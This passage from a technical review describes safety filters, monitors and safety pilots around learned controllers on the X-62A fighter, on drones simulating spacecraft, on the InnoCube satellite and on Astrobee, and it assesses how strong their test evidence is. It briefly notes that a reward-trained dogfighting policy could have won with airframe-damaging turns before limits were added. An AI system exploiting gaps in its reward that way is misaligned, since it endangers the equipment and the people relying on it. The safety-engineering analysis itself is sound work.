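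Zhang and colleagues also tested a policy trained without the filter but run with it. On a simulated car task, this policy had a reward of 9.0 and a safety rate of 98.4 per cent, compared with 19.2 and 100 per cent for a policy trained and run with the filter. They apply the optimality theorem to their method, but state that it guarantees nothing about the deployed controller because the learned filter is not perfect. They showed the real robot recovering from a light push and falling away from the protected area after a strong one, but did not measure how often either response succeeds.

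## The X-62A fighter: a barrier filter on human pilots, and learned pilots in flight

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. In 2024, a barrier filter flew on it and corrected a human pilot's commands. Learned policies have flown the aircraft since December 2022, but with other safeguards. In 2022, researchers planned a flight test of a filter that would correct a neural network, but that test does not appear to have taken place.

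### A fighter that can imitate other aircraft

The Air Force Test Pilot School operates the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The aircraft is known as VISTA, short for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft, because engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. Since a recent upgrade, it can also take flight commands from software. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

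*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes the X-62A's built-in protection. Experiments are limited to part of the range of speeds, attitudes and loads that an F-16 can fly. A monitor tracks quantities such as the roll rate, the deflection of the control surfaces and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If one of them passes its limit, a *safety trip* disconnects the experimental software, and the safety pilot then flies the aircraft as an ordinary F-16. The experiment's limits are tighter than the aircraft's own, so the pilot has room to recover.

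This is a simple form of run time assurance. It protects the aircraft, but each trip ends the test, so a filter that makes smaller corrections earlier would be useful.

### A turn that defines the safe set

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues built such a filter, called Guardrails (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). Its backup controller flies a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever is shorter. The turn takes the aircraft away from a *geofence*, a boundary on the map that it must not cross. Because the turn is level, it also keeps the aircraft between a minimum and maximum altitude.

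In a turn, the wings have to produce more lift than in straight flight. The *load factor* $N_z$ measures this in multiples of the aircraft's weight, which the pilot feels as g. For a steady level turn at bank angle $\phi$ and speed $V$, the load factor and the radius are

$$N_z=\frac{1}{\cos\phi},\qquad R=\frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}.$$

An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second and banked at 60 degrees turns with a radius of about 2.35 kilometres, and the pilot feels 2 g. If it is flying straight at a geofence, it has to start turning a little more than 2.35 kilometres away, because it also needs time to roll into the bank.

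Like model predictive shielding, Guardrails simulates its backup manoeuvre from the current state. Let $x_b(\theta)$ be the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the turn, and let $h$ be the margin to the nearest limit, negative if the aircraft is beyond it. A second function, $h_b$, is non-negative in the *backup set*, the states in which the turn is complete. The program computes

$$h_I(x)=\min\Big\{\,h_b\big(x_b(T)\big),\;\min_{0\le\theta\le T}h\big(x_b(\theta)\big)\Big\},$$

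where $T$ is the length of the simulation. If $h_I$ is non-negative, the aircraft can complete the turn within $T$ seconds without breaking a limit on the way. The *implicit safe set* $S$ contains all such states. At the speed and bank in the example, half a circle takes 37 seconds, so $T$ must be at least that long.

The set is implicit because it is not stored on a grid. Guardrails only has to check whether the current state is in the set, which takes one simulated turn.

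### Blending two commands

Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup controller's:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

The share $\lambda$ is close to 0 far inside the safe set and reaches 1 at its boundary. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly $\lambda$ rises.

Suppose the only limit is the geofence, $h$ is the distance to it in kilometres, and $\beta=1$. Suppose also that the aircraft can finish its turn within $T$, so that only distance matters, ignoring the time needed to roll. An aircraft flying straight at the fence from 4.35 kilometres away could turn with 2 kilometres to spare, so $h_I=2$ and the backup controller has 14 per cent of the control. At 2.45 kilometres, $h_I=0.1$ and its share is 90 per cent. If the pilot commands no roll and the backup controller commands 20 degrees per second, the blended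 command is 2.7 degrees per second at the first distance and 18 at the second. A pilot who keeps flying at the fence therefore feels the aircraft bank gently at first, then more firmly.

Most barrier filters instead solve a quadratic program to find the smallest safe correction. With an implicit set, this requires the gradient of $h_I$, which depends on how each predicted state variable changes with each starting value. The aircraft model has eight state variables, so the filter would have to simulate 64 of these sensitivities alongside the turn. Blending needs only the value of $h_I$, but its correction isn't the smallest possible. The share $\lambda$ depends on the aircraft's position and motion, regardless of what the pilot commands, so near the boundary the backup controller also alters commands that are already safe.

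### Why the aircraft stays in the set

If the backup controller flies alone from a state in $S$, the aircraft stays in $S$ because the rest of a safe turn is also safe, as in model predictive shielding. This assumes that the model is exact and that the backup controller can hold the aircraft in the backup set indefinitely without breaking a limit.

The aircraft still can't leave $S$ with a pilot flying, for any pilot and any positive $\beta$. Its state changes continuously, so it would first have to reach the boundary, where $h_I=0$. There $\lambda=1$, so the backup controller has full control and keeps the aircraft in $S$. The blended command also respects the limits on roll rate and load factor commands, because a weighted average of two permitted commands lies between them.

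The theorem's only requirement of the pilot is that, at any given moment, commands vary smoothly enough with the state. They may still jump from one moment to the next. Most neural networks with continuous outputs meet this requirement, so the theorem would cover many learned policies. It would not cover a policy that picks from a short list of manoeuvres, because a tiny change in the state could switch its choice.

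### A point mass in still air

The proof applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point mass that always flies where its nose points. The model's eight variables are three angles, three coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor. It leaves out wind, and it has no equation for airspeed because Guardrails does not control speed.

Wind can matter over a manoeuvre this long. In the 60-degree turn at 200 metres per second, a wind of 20 metres per second towards the geofence would carry the aircraft about 380 metres closer to it than the model predicts. A designer can add a margin for wind, but the theorem doesn't specify one.

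The model also simplifies how the aircraft responds to commands. The load factor follows its command $u_z$ according to

$$\dot N_z=\frac{u_z-N_z}{\tau_z},$$

where $\tau_z$ is a time constant. If the command is 4 g, the load factor in this model rises towards 4 g and never exceeds it. Singletary and colleagues therefore enforced the g limits by simply capping the command, without using the backup turn.

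### Pilots told to attack the limits

Guardrails flew on the X-62A in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. The flights covered 14 test points, each a planned manoeuvre with a set of limits, and the pilots were told to try to break those limits.

| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor from 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed within the limits, but the measured load went slightly over |
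| Altitude from 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed up against the ceiling, then down against the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with a mild up-and-down motion |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed there |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Flew at the fence in a shallow dive | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up before the floor |
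| Geofence, floor and load factor | Attacked repeatedly, for 10 minutes in one test | The fence and floor held, with slight g overshoots |

In one combined test, the pilot banked 75 degrees towards the fence while descending, then pulled up hard at the altitude floor. Guardrails turned the aircraft away from the fence and allowed the pull-up, but capped the command at 4 g.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g in several tests. This happened because the model doesn't account for the real aircraft overshooting its commands. A small margin on the command or a better model of the response would probably prevent it.

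The blending caused the oscillation near the altitude limits. As the pilot pushed the aircraft towards the floor, the backup controller's share of control grew and the aircraft rose. That share then fell, the pilot's command pushed the aircraft down again, and the cycle repeated. A blending function that took more control from the pilot near the limit would reduce the oscillation, but Singletary and colleagues decided against this because they wanted the pilot to keep some control. In the altitude test, $\lambda$ never reached 1.

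Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, so it restricted pilots more than necessary. A larger $\beta$ would delay the intervention but make it more abrupt. Better backup manoeuvres could also help, because a pilot descending towards a floor may be able to pull up sooner than a controller that is also starting a 180-degree turn.

During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the model can't predict. Steep turns create a lot of drag, and a wing's maximum lift is proportional to the square of its speed. If the speed drops by 30 per cent, the wing can produce only about half as much lift, and the aircraft may no longer be able to make the backup turn. Singletary and colleagues propose limiting pitch and angle of attack to prevent such losses of speed.

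These flights are strong evidence that the method works on a real fighter under deliberate attack, but they cannot establish a low failure rate. Even if the 14 test points had been independent random trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 19 per cent. Singletary also heads 3Laws, a company that develops safety software for robots, so an independent test would be valuable.

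A human pilot gave the commands in all of these tests. Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as suitable for AI pilots too, and the theorem supports this, but a learned policy may behave differently from a person. It could change its commands many times a second, which would be a much harder test of the simple model of the aircraft's response than a steady pull on the stick.

### A learned controller behind a filter, in simulation

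Some of the same researchers had already put a barrier filter around a learned controller for this aircraft, though only in simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. The simulated X-62A started on a course towards another aircraft, and the filter had to steer it clear.

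Finding a barrier function for an aircraft is difficult because the controls affect its position only indirectly. To turn, an aircraft has to roll, which changes its heading and then its path. A barrier function based on distance alone gives the filter no control input to correct. Adding the aircraft's velocity brings in acceleration and pitch, but not roll. Molnar and colleagues found that this filter can avoid another aircraft but may fail at a geofence, where the aircraft has to turn. They solved the problem with *backstepping*, a method that builds the barrier function in stages, working back from position to the roll command.

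Molnar and colleagues designed the filter using a model with seven state variables and tested it on a much more detailed one, which engineers had fitted to flight data. The filter avoided the collision, but its proof assumes unlimited control inputs. The simulator stopped a run if the aircraft exceeded its limits on quantities such as angle of attack or load, and they tuned the filter by hand until the aircraft stayed within those limits. Guardrails removes this weakness for its two commands because its backup turn already respects the limits on those commands.

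### Learned pilots in real dogfights

The learned pilots on the X-62A came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In August 2020, programs competed in simulated dogfights, and the winner then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four organisations flew their programs on the real aircraft against simulated opponents in December 2022. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations.

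The programs learned by flying billions of simulated engagements and receiving rewards for good decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. A policy trained this way could win with turns that would damage a real aircraft. Engineers added structural limits before the live flights.

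In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally flying nose to nose. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the closest distance as 2,000 feet, at 1,200 miles per hour. If this was the closing speed, the two aircraft were just over a second apart, which would leave a safety pilot almost no time to react to a mistake. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these flights as the first in which AI flew an F-16 against a human pilot within visual range.

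The programme used several safeguards:

- **Simulation first:** each team tested its program in a software simulation and then with the flight hardware, as *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.
- **A separate space in the flight controls:** the learned pilots sent their commands to a part of the system that engineers call a "sandbox", as if they were flying a simulated aircraft.
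- **Safety trips:** these enforced the permitted flight envelope, helped prevent collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and restricted the use of weapons, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.
- **Safety pilots:** they could disengage the AI with a switch that did not depend on it.

According to Kohler's official statement, the test pilots never had to use this switch during the dogfights. An official in a DARPA video quoted by TWZ says the AI did not violate the training rules, which set safety and ethical standards for pilots. These results are encouraging, but the statement does not give the number of engagements or automatic safety trips, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it. DARPA has also kept the winners of the dogfights secret.

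Between December 2022 and September 2023, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 test flights and reprogrammed the learned pilots almost daily. This let them correct problems quickly, but it makes the flights weak evidence about any single version of the software.

James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, acknowledged that no civil or military process existed for certifying machine learning in flight-critical systems. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) explains that neural controllers are difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's airworthiness criteria because they are so complex and may continue to learn. The paper examines how engineers could build a case for certification by surrounding the network with run time assurance. Most of the proof would then concern a much simpler component that stays the same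 when the network changes.

### Missile evasion and the tests of 2026

In autumn 2025, learned pilots flew the X-62A in Have Remy, a project in which Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin trained programs to evade missiles. The simulators randomly varied the aircraft's behaviour during training so that the real aircraft would probably fall within the range the policies had experienced. Aerospace America reports that at least five policies reached the final stage, which consisted of about six flights against simulated missiles. Each run ended when the aircraft evaded the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety parameter, and the crew then took over.

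One policy surprised the crew by rolling right to turn left, then pushing the nose toward the aircraft's belly, so that they floated out of their seats under negative g. Nothing suggests that this endangered the aircraft, but it shows that a learned policy may use any manoeuvre its limits allow. A minimum load factor of 0.2 g, as in the Guardrails tests, would have prevented this one.

The project also tested algorithms that monitor how closely a policy's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Such a monitor could warn a crew that safety results from simulation no longer apply. The flights covered more than 100 test points, and engineers could correct the software and test the update within hours.

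Two further test programmes flew in April 2026. In HAVE HEAT, AI used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards other aircraft. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that the AI completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. Earlier learned pilots on the X-62A did not have to rely on real sensors of this kind, which can miss a target or misjudge its position.

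HAVE HOLIDAYS is more relevant to safety filters. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that HAVE HOLIDAYS installed an outside supplier's autonomous agent and tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits. One of its flights took place on 29 April 2026, according to a U.S. Air Force photo caption, and may have been the first on the X-62A in which a modern filter supervised an AI pilot. However, Kohler does not explain how the rules work, whether they supervised the new agent, or how often they intervened, so the test cannot yet be compared with Guardrails.

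### Have Leash: looking for hazards before the flight

Hobbs and colleagues had planned such a combination in 2022, in a proposed flight test named Have Leash. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. A barrier filter would prevent collisions and enforce a geofence. The aircraft's own monitor and a safety pilot would provide further protection. The test aircraft would be either the X-62A or a modified Learjet. They also planned to compare networks trained with and without the filter.

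Before building the system, Hobbs and colleagues looked for ways it could fail. They used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that maps every controller in a system, human or automatic, and every signal between them. For each signal, analysts ask what would happen if it were wrong, missing, badly timed, or too long or too short. They then work out possible causes and write a requirement to prevent each one. The method can find accidents that happen even when every component works as designed.

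Most of the hazards they found lie outside a barrier filter's proof, which assumes correct data, working connections and a safe starting state.

| Hazard | Why the filter may not prevent an accident | Proposed protection |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fault, or loss of GPS or data | The filter calculates with false or missing positions | Check that values are plausible, and alert the pilot |
| Wrong units or a wrong geofence | The filter enforces the wrong limit, or the aircraft misreads its command | Use agreed formats, and check entries before use |
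| Activation too close to a limit | No available action can keep the aircraft safe | Check the starting position first |
| A slow calculation or clocks that disagree | The right command arrives too late | Use a common clock, and leave spare computing time |
| Jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead | The filter has no information about it | Penalise it in training, and rely on the safety pilot |
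| A pilot who is unconscious, distracted or disoriented | The last line of defence is missing | Check the pilot's health, and end the test early |
| A wrong status display | The pilot may not realise that nobody else is flying | Detect and report faults in the monitor |

A correct calculation can still cause an accident if the units are mixed up. If the filter computes a safe speed of 500 feet per second, or 296 knots, and the flight controls treat the number as knots, they will command a speed almost 70 per cent too high. The filter may also create a hazard, since its evasive manoeuvre could take the wingman through the lead's jet wash.

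The analysis also shows that the layers of protection are less independent than they look, because the network, the filter and the monitor all receive the same measurements from the aircraft. If the filter and the monitor each missed a danger once in 1,000 cases, independently of each other, both would miss it once in a million. But if a sensor fault that misleads both occurs once in 10,000 cases, they will fail together about 100 times as often. The safety pilot has a separate source of information, the view out of the window, so the plan requires the pilot to keep the lead aircraft in sight.

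Other conditions are desirable but not strict, and the filter does not enforce them. For example, when the two aircraft are within 500 feet, the wingman should stay behind and no higher than the lead so that the safety pilot can see it. The network learns these conditions through penalties during training, and the safety pilot decides whether a violation is serious enough to warrant intervention. Hobbs and colleagues left some questions open, including how much room to leave between the filter's limits and the monitor's, since too little would cause needless safety trips and too much would make the filter overcautious.

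Engineers have used the same method before flying a real aircraft with a learned controller. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, applied it to the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft flown in July 2023 by policies trained with reinforcement learning.

Have Leash probably never flew as planned. Hobbs and colleagues call it "hypothetical", and one of their aims was the first test of a correcting filter on a full-scale aircraft. In 2024, Molnar and colleagues, including Hobbs, still described hardware tests as future work. In 2026, Singletary and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, Guardrails was the first barrier-based controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft, which would be false if Have Leash had flown with its barrier filter before September 2024.

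## Spacecraft control: run time assurance on drones and a learned controller in orbit

An uncrewed spacecraft has no safety pilot like the one in the X-62A, so the backup for a failing learned controller usually has to be automatic. Because launches are also expensive, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory began with drones. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew quadrotors along the paths of simulated spacecraft. Neural networks set the thrust, and a barrier filter corrected it. In late 2025, a German team used a learned controller to turn a real satellite, with a much simpler safeguard.

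### Flying around another spacecraft

In the inspection task, an active spacecraft, the *deputy*, flies around a passive one, the *chief*, until it has seen 99 points on the chief's surface. The equations of motion give the deputy's position relative to the chief, which orbits the Earth once every 102 minutes:

$$\ddot x=3n^2x+2n\dot y+\frac{F_x}{m},\qquad \ddot y=-2n\dot x+\frac{F_y}{m},\qquad \ddot z=-n^2z+\frac{F_z}{m}.$$

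Here $x$ points away from the Earth, $y$ points along the chief's orbit, and $z$ is at right angles to both. The deputy's mass $m$ is 12 kilograms, its thrust $F$ is at most 1 newton along each axis, and the chief's orbital rate $n$ is 0.001027 radians per second. This model, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, is a linear approximation for two craft that are close together.

The terms with $n$ make the deputy drift even with its thrusters off. If it starts at rest 100 metres above the chief, it will be 155 metres above it ten minutes later. The thrusters can easily overcome this drift. Its initial acceleration is about 0.0003 metres per second squared, while full thrust along one axis gives 0.083.

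### Six limits in one filter

The filter enforces six barrier conditions. In the table, $r$ is the distance in metres between the centres of the two craft, and $a=0.078$ metres per second squared is the deceleration that the filter assumes is available.

| Rule | Condition, in metres per second |
|---|---|
| Do not hit the chief | approach speed ≤ $\sqrt{2a(r-10)}$ |
| Stay within 1 kilometre | speed away from the chief ≤ $\sqrt{2a(1000-r)}$ |
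| Slow down near the chief | speed ≤ $0.2+0.00205\,r$ |
| Do not manoeuvre fast (three conditions) | speed along each axis ≤ 1 |

The first condition is the braking rule for a car approaching a wall. Each craft counts as a sphere with a radius of 5 metres, so two craft touch at $r=10$. At 50 metres, the first condition alone would allow an approach at 2.5 metres per second, but the third allows only 0.30. On a direct approach, the first is stricter than the third only in about the last 30 centimetres.

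The filter enforces all six conditions at once by solving a single quadratic program, in which each condition excludes the thrust commands on one side of a plane. This guarantees safety only if, in every safe state, at least one command meets all six conditions. Limited thrust is less of a problem here than for the heavy quadrotor in Kushwaha and Biron's study. Orbital drift aside, a deputy approaching at 0.3 metres per second needs less than 1 per cent of its maximum thrust to keep within the third rule.

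### Nine drone flights

Dunlap and colleagues trained the networks in simulation without the safety limits. They then flew six experiments *open loop*, with the network and filter receiving only the simulated spacecraft's state while a drone followed the simulated path. They repeated three of these *closed loop*, giving the network and filter the drone's measured position and speed instead.

| Experiment | Filter | Open loop | Closed loop |
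|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Network inspects the chief | off | Drone followed the path with small deviations | Thrust fluctuated rapidly, and the path led towards the laboratory wall |
| 2. Conventional controller heads for the chief | on | Simulated craft stayed 10 metres away, but the drone crossed the limit | Both crossed the limit, then stayed near it |
| 3. Network from experiment 1 | on | Filter often reduced the speed, and the network missed some points | Much like experiment 1 |
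| 4. Network that also observes the Sun's direction and its own progress | off | Larger, slower orbit | not flown |
| 5 and 6. Best-performing networks | on | Drone followed more complex paths | not flown |

The second experiment was a deliberate attempt to cause a collision. The drone's violation in the open-loop flight was unsurprising, because the filter had no information about the drone. The closed-loop violation is more serious, because crossing the 10-metre limit counts as a collision in the model. The barrier condition also applies outside the safe set, so the filter kept the craft near the limit instead of letting it continue to the chief's centre. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a filter that allows for disturbances, which would add a margin.

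In the closed-loop versions of experiments 1 and 3, a separate filter, based on the drone's own dynamics rather than the spacecraft's limits, had to keep the drone from hitting the laboratory wall. The study describes the spacecraft filter's interventions in experiment 3 as frequent but doesn't report their number or the total number of violations. Only four of the nine flights combined a learned controller with the spacecraft filter, and only one of those was closed loop, so there are too few flights to establish a failure rate.

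The drones exposed the controllers to noisy measurements and imperfect tracking, but the scaling magnified the noise. In the first three experiments, 1.5 centimetres in the laboratory represented about 1 metre in space, and 1 second represented 10. An error of 1 centimetre per second in the drone's speed therefore became 6.5 centimetres per second for the spacecraft, about a fifth of its speed limit at 50 metres. A real spacecraft's sensors may be more or less accurate.

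A drone also uses its rotors to imitate a simulated path, so these flights provide no evidence about real thrusters, fuel moving in a tank or navigation in orbit. The model leaves out attitude (the direction a craft points) and assumes the deputy always faces the chief.

### What the STARS programme added

The drone flights were part of Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS), a three-year Air Force programme. Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues (2025) report in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* that run time assurance during training can guide a network towards safe and successful behaviour. But, as with the humanoid and quadrotor policies, the network comes to depend on the filter unless the reward penalises interventions.

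STARS extended the filter to 14 constraints, including limits on temperature, battery charge and pointing sensors at the Sun. Some limits, such as total fuel use, do not fit the barrier form, so a second filter switches to a backup controller when necessary. A prototype interface lets operators change the limits, rank them or turn them off, which is useful when a mission changes, but the filter does not enforce limits that are turned off.

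The networks and most versions of the filter ran in well under 2 milliseconds on processors suitable for some space missions. The STARS team and researchers at Stanford also proved directly that one small network, which docks in two dimensions, eventually docks the deputy from any start in a bounded region and never docks it above a safe speed. Hobbs and colleagues note that such proofs are still limited to systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics.

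Their summary of the drone tests is more favourable than the original results. It describes the closed-loop system as staying on task while satisfying its safety constraints, and omits the violation in the collision experiment.

### A learned controller for InnoCube

The University of Würzburg and TU Berlin developed InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that turns the satellite to a commanded attitude and holds it there. The network controls three *reaction wheels*, one for each axis. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite turns in the other.

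Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the attitude error, the rotation rates and the wheel speeds from the current and previous steps, and outputs three torque commands. It has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Training used PPO in two stages. The first taught the network to reach random attitudes. The second adapted it to safety limits the operators tightened after launch, penalizing it for turning faster than 10 degrees per second and for changing torque abruptly. The second stage alone lasted a billion steps, or about 32 years of simulated time.

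The simulator varied the conditions so that the real satellite would probably fall within the range the network had experienced:

- **Moments of inertia**, which determine how hard the satellite is to turn, varied by up to 15 per cent on each axis.
- **Sensor noise** came from measurements in a vacuum chamber, enlarged by 20 per cent.
- **Magnetic disturbance:** the satellite's electromagnets partly cancel its own magnetism, and the simulated correction was wrong by up to 25 per cent.
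- **Initial rotation** was up to 5 degrees per second on each axis.

The real wheels also had faults that the simulator left out. They sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, failed to follow commands near zero speed, or reported jumps in speed that had not happened.

### The Safety Cage

A separate program, the *Safety Cage*, monitors the satellite while the controller runs. Its limits are 1,500 revolutions per minute for two wheels and 700 for the third, a rotation rate of 20 degrees per second on each axis, and 15 minutes per experiment. Wheel acceleration is limited to 100 revolutions per minute per second. If the satellite exceeds a limit, the cage disables the controller and sends no more commands to the wheels or electromagnets. After a set time, it switches the wheels off.

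The wheel limits matter because a wheel that stops passes its angular momentum to the satellite. Based on the published moments of inertia, a wheel that stops from its limit could turn a stationary satellite at about 12 degrees per second around either short axis, or 24 around the long axis. The wheel limits alone therefore do not guarantee a rate below 20 degrees per second.

Like the safety trip on the X-62A, the cage ends the manoeuvre instead of correcting it. It reacts to rotation rate only after the satellite has exceeded the limit.

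### Thirteen turns in orbit

The first test, on 30 October 2025, used the network from the first training stage, which brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds. In December, Djebko and colleagues compared the final network with InnoCube's standard proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which computes a torque from the attitude error and the rotation rate. They counted a turn as successful if the error stayed below 1 degree on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

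| Test | Learned controller | PD controller | Error limit at which every PD turn succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, mostly the same 120-degree turn | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1.8 degrees |
| Six different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2.0 degrees |

The learned controller took 44 to 124 seconds to settle in orbit, compared with 14 to 96 seconds in simulations of the same turns, but its final accuracy was no worse.

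InnoCube's original mission needed pointing accuracy no finer than 17 degrees, so its engineers had not tuned the PD controller for precision. Djebko and colleagues present this controller as a reference for the satellite's usual behaviour. The comparison therefore does not show that learned controllers are better than PD controllers in general.

The PD controller's errors were mostly in roll, the rotation around the long axis, and the published settings suggest a reason. For a roll error of 2 degrees, the controller commands a torque of about $1.4\times10^{-5}$ newton metres, just below the smallest torque in the simulator's wheel model, $1.5\times10^{-5}$. If the real wheels have a similar threshold, they would not respond to such a small command, and a higher gain in roll might remove much of the difference.

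The satellite also estimated its attitude only by adding up rotation rates from its gyroscopes. An uncorrected gyroscope error of 0.01 degrees per second would turn it 1 degree off target in 100 seconds, and the results would not show it. The figures therefore measure how well each controller followed the estimated attitude, not how accurately the satellite pointed in space.

Djebko and colleagues tested the network's accuracy and its compliance with the limits, but they proved no stability or safety property and left formal verification to future work. Even if the 13 turns had been independent random trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 21 per cent. The Safety Cage never had to intervene, which is a good result for the network but means the flights did not test the cage against a failing controller.

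### Why docking is less forgiving

InnoCube can survive a failed turn because it has solar panels on all its long sides and collects more energy than it uses even while tumbling. Its orbit hardly changes, nothing is nearby to hit, and operators can reset the controller and try again. Some satellites lack this advantage because they need to keep their panels or antennas pointed in a particular direction.

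During docking, switching the controller off may cause a collision. Ignoring orbital drift, a deputy 50 metres from the chief and approaching at 0.3 metres per second would reach it in just under three minutes with its thrusters off. Hobbs and colleagues recall that in 2005 a series of faults caused NASA's DART spacecraft to collide with the satellite it was approaching. One of the STARS constraints therefore requires the deputy to stay on a path that would miss the chief even if the deputy lost power.

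In *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) used a learned policy to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot 30 centimetres wide that moves with fans, inside the International Space Station. On 27 May 2025, the robot attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. During the first docking attempt, the position error exceeded a preset threshold, and the software switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

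The fallback had to keep controlling the robot, since an idle robot could have drifted into something. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause but suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its position. The standard controller relies on the same estimate, so a lasting error could have affected it as well.

Astrobee's success criteria were also looser than InnoCube's, at 10 centimetres and 20 degrees. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) report in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* that the policy met them in about 92 per cent of simulated trials, compared with less than 10 per cent for a policy trained without gradually increasing the difficulty. In orbit, the learned policy performed the undocking manoeuvre less accurately than the standard controller did in simulation. Chapin and colleagues say that verifiable safety guarantees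 require further research.

### Two flights in 203 papers

*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers on applications of reinforcement learning, from a search that ran up to October 2026. It assigns each paper to one main kind of test.

| Main kind of test | Papers |
|---|---|
| In orbit | 3 |
| Physical test bed | 4 |
| Control hardware connected to a simulation or test rig | 5 |
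| Space processor or flight software | 2 |
| Simulation with randomised or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
| High-fidelity simulation | 6 |
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |

The three papers on orbital tests describe only two demonstrations, InnoCube and Astrobee. An earlier project on the European Space Agency's OPS-SAT satellite tested its software and connections in orbit but never ran the learning-based controller there.

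Most of the other systems have been tested only in simulation. Lu and colleagues find that the evidence is uneven on safety, performance outside the training conditions and operation on spacecraft hardware. The cost of spacecraft makes these gaps harder to close. Chapin and colleagues note that even an ordinary communications satellite can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so operators prefer control software that engineers can analyse mathematically. Hobbs and colleagues write that many organisations are unwilling to launch experimental autonomous software even when they have the opportunity.

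For simple networks, computing power is a smaller obstacle than showing that the whole system remains safe when a sensor, a wheel or the network fails. InnoCube's 40-megahertz processor needs about 38 milliseconds for each decision and has a full second available. Neither InnoCube nor Astrobee used a barrier filter, so the survey's orbital demonstrations do not include the combination that Dunlap and colleagues tested on drones.
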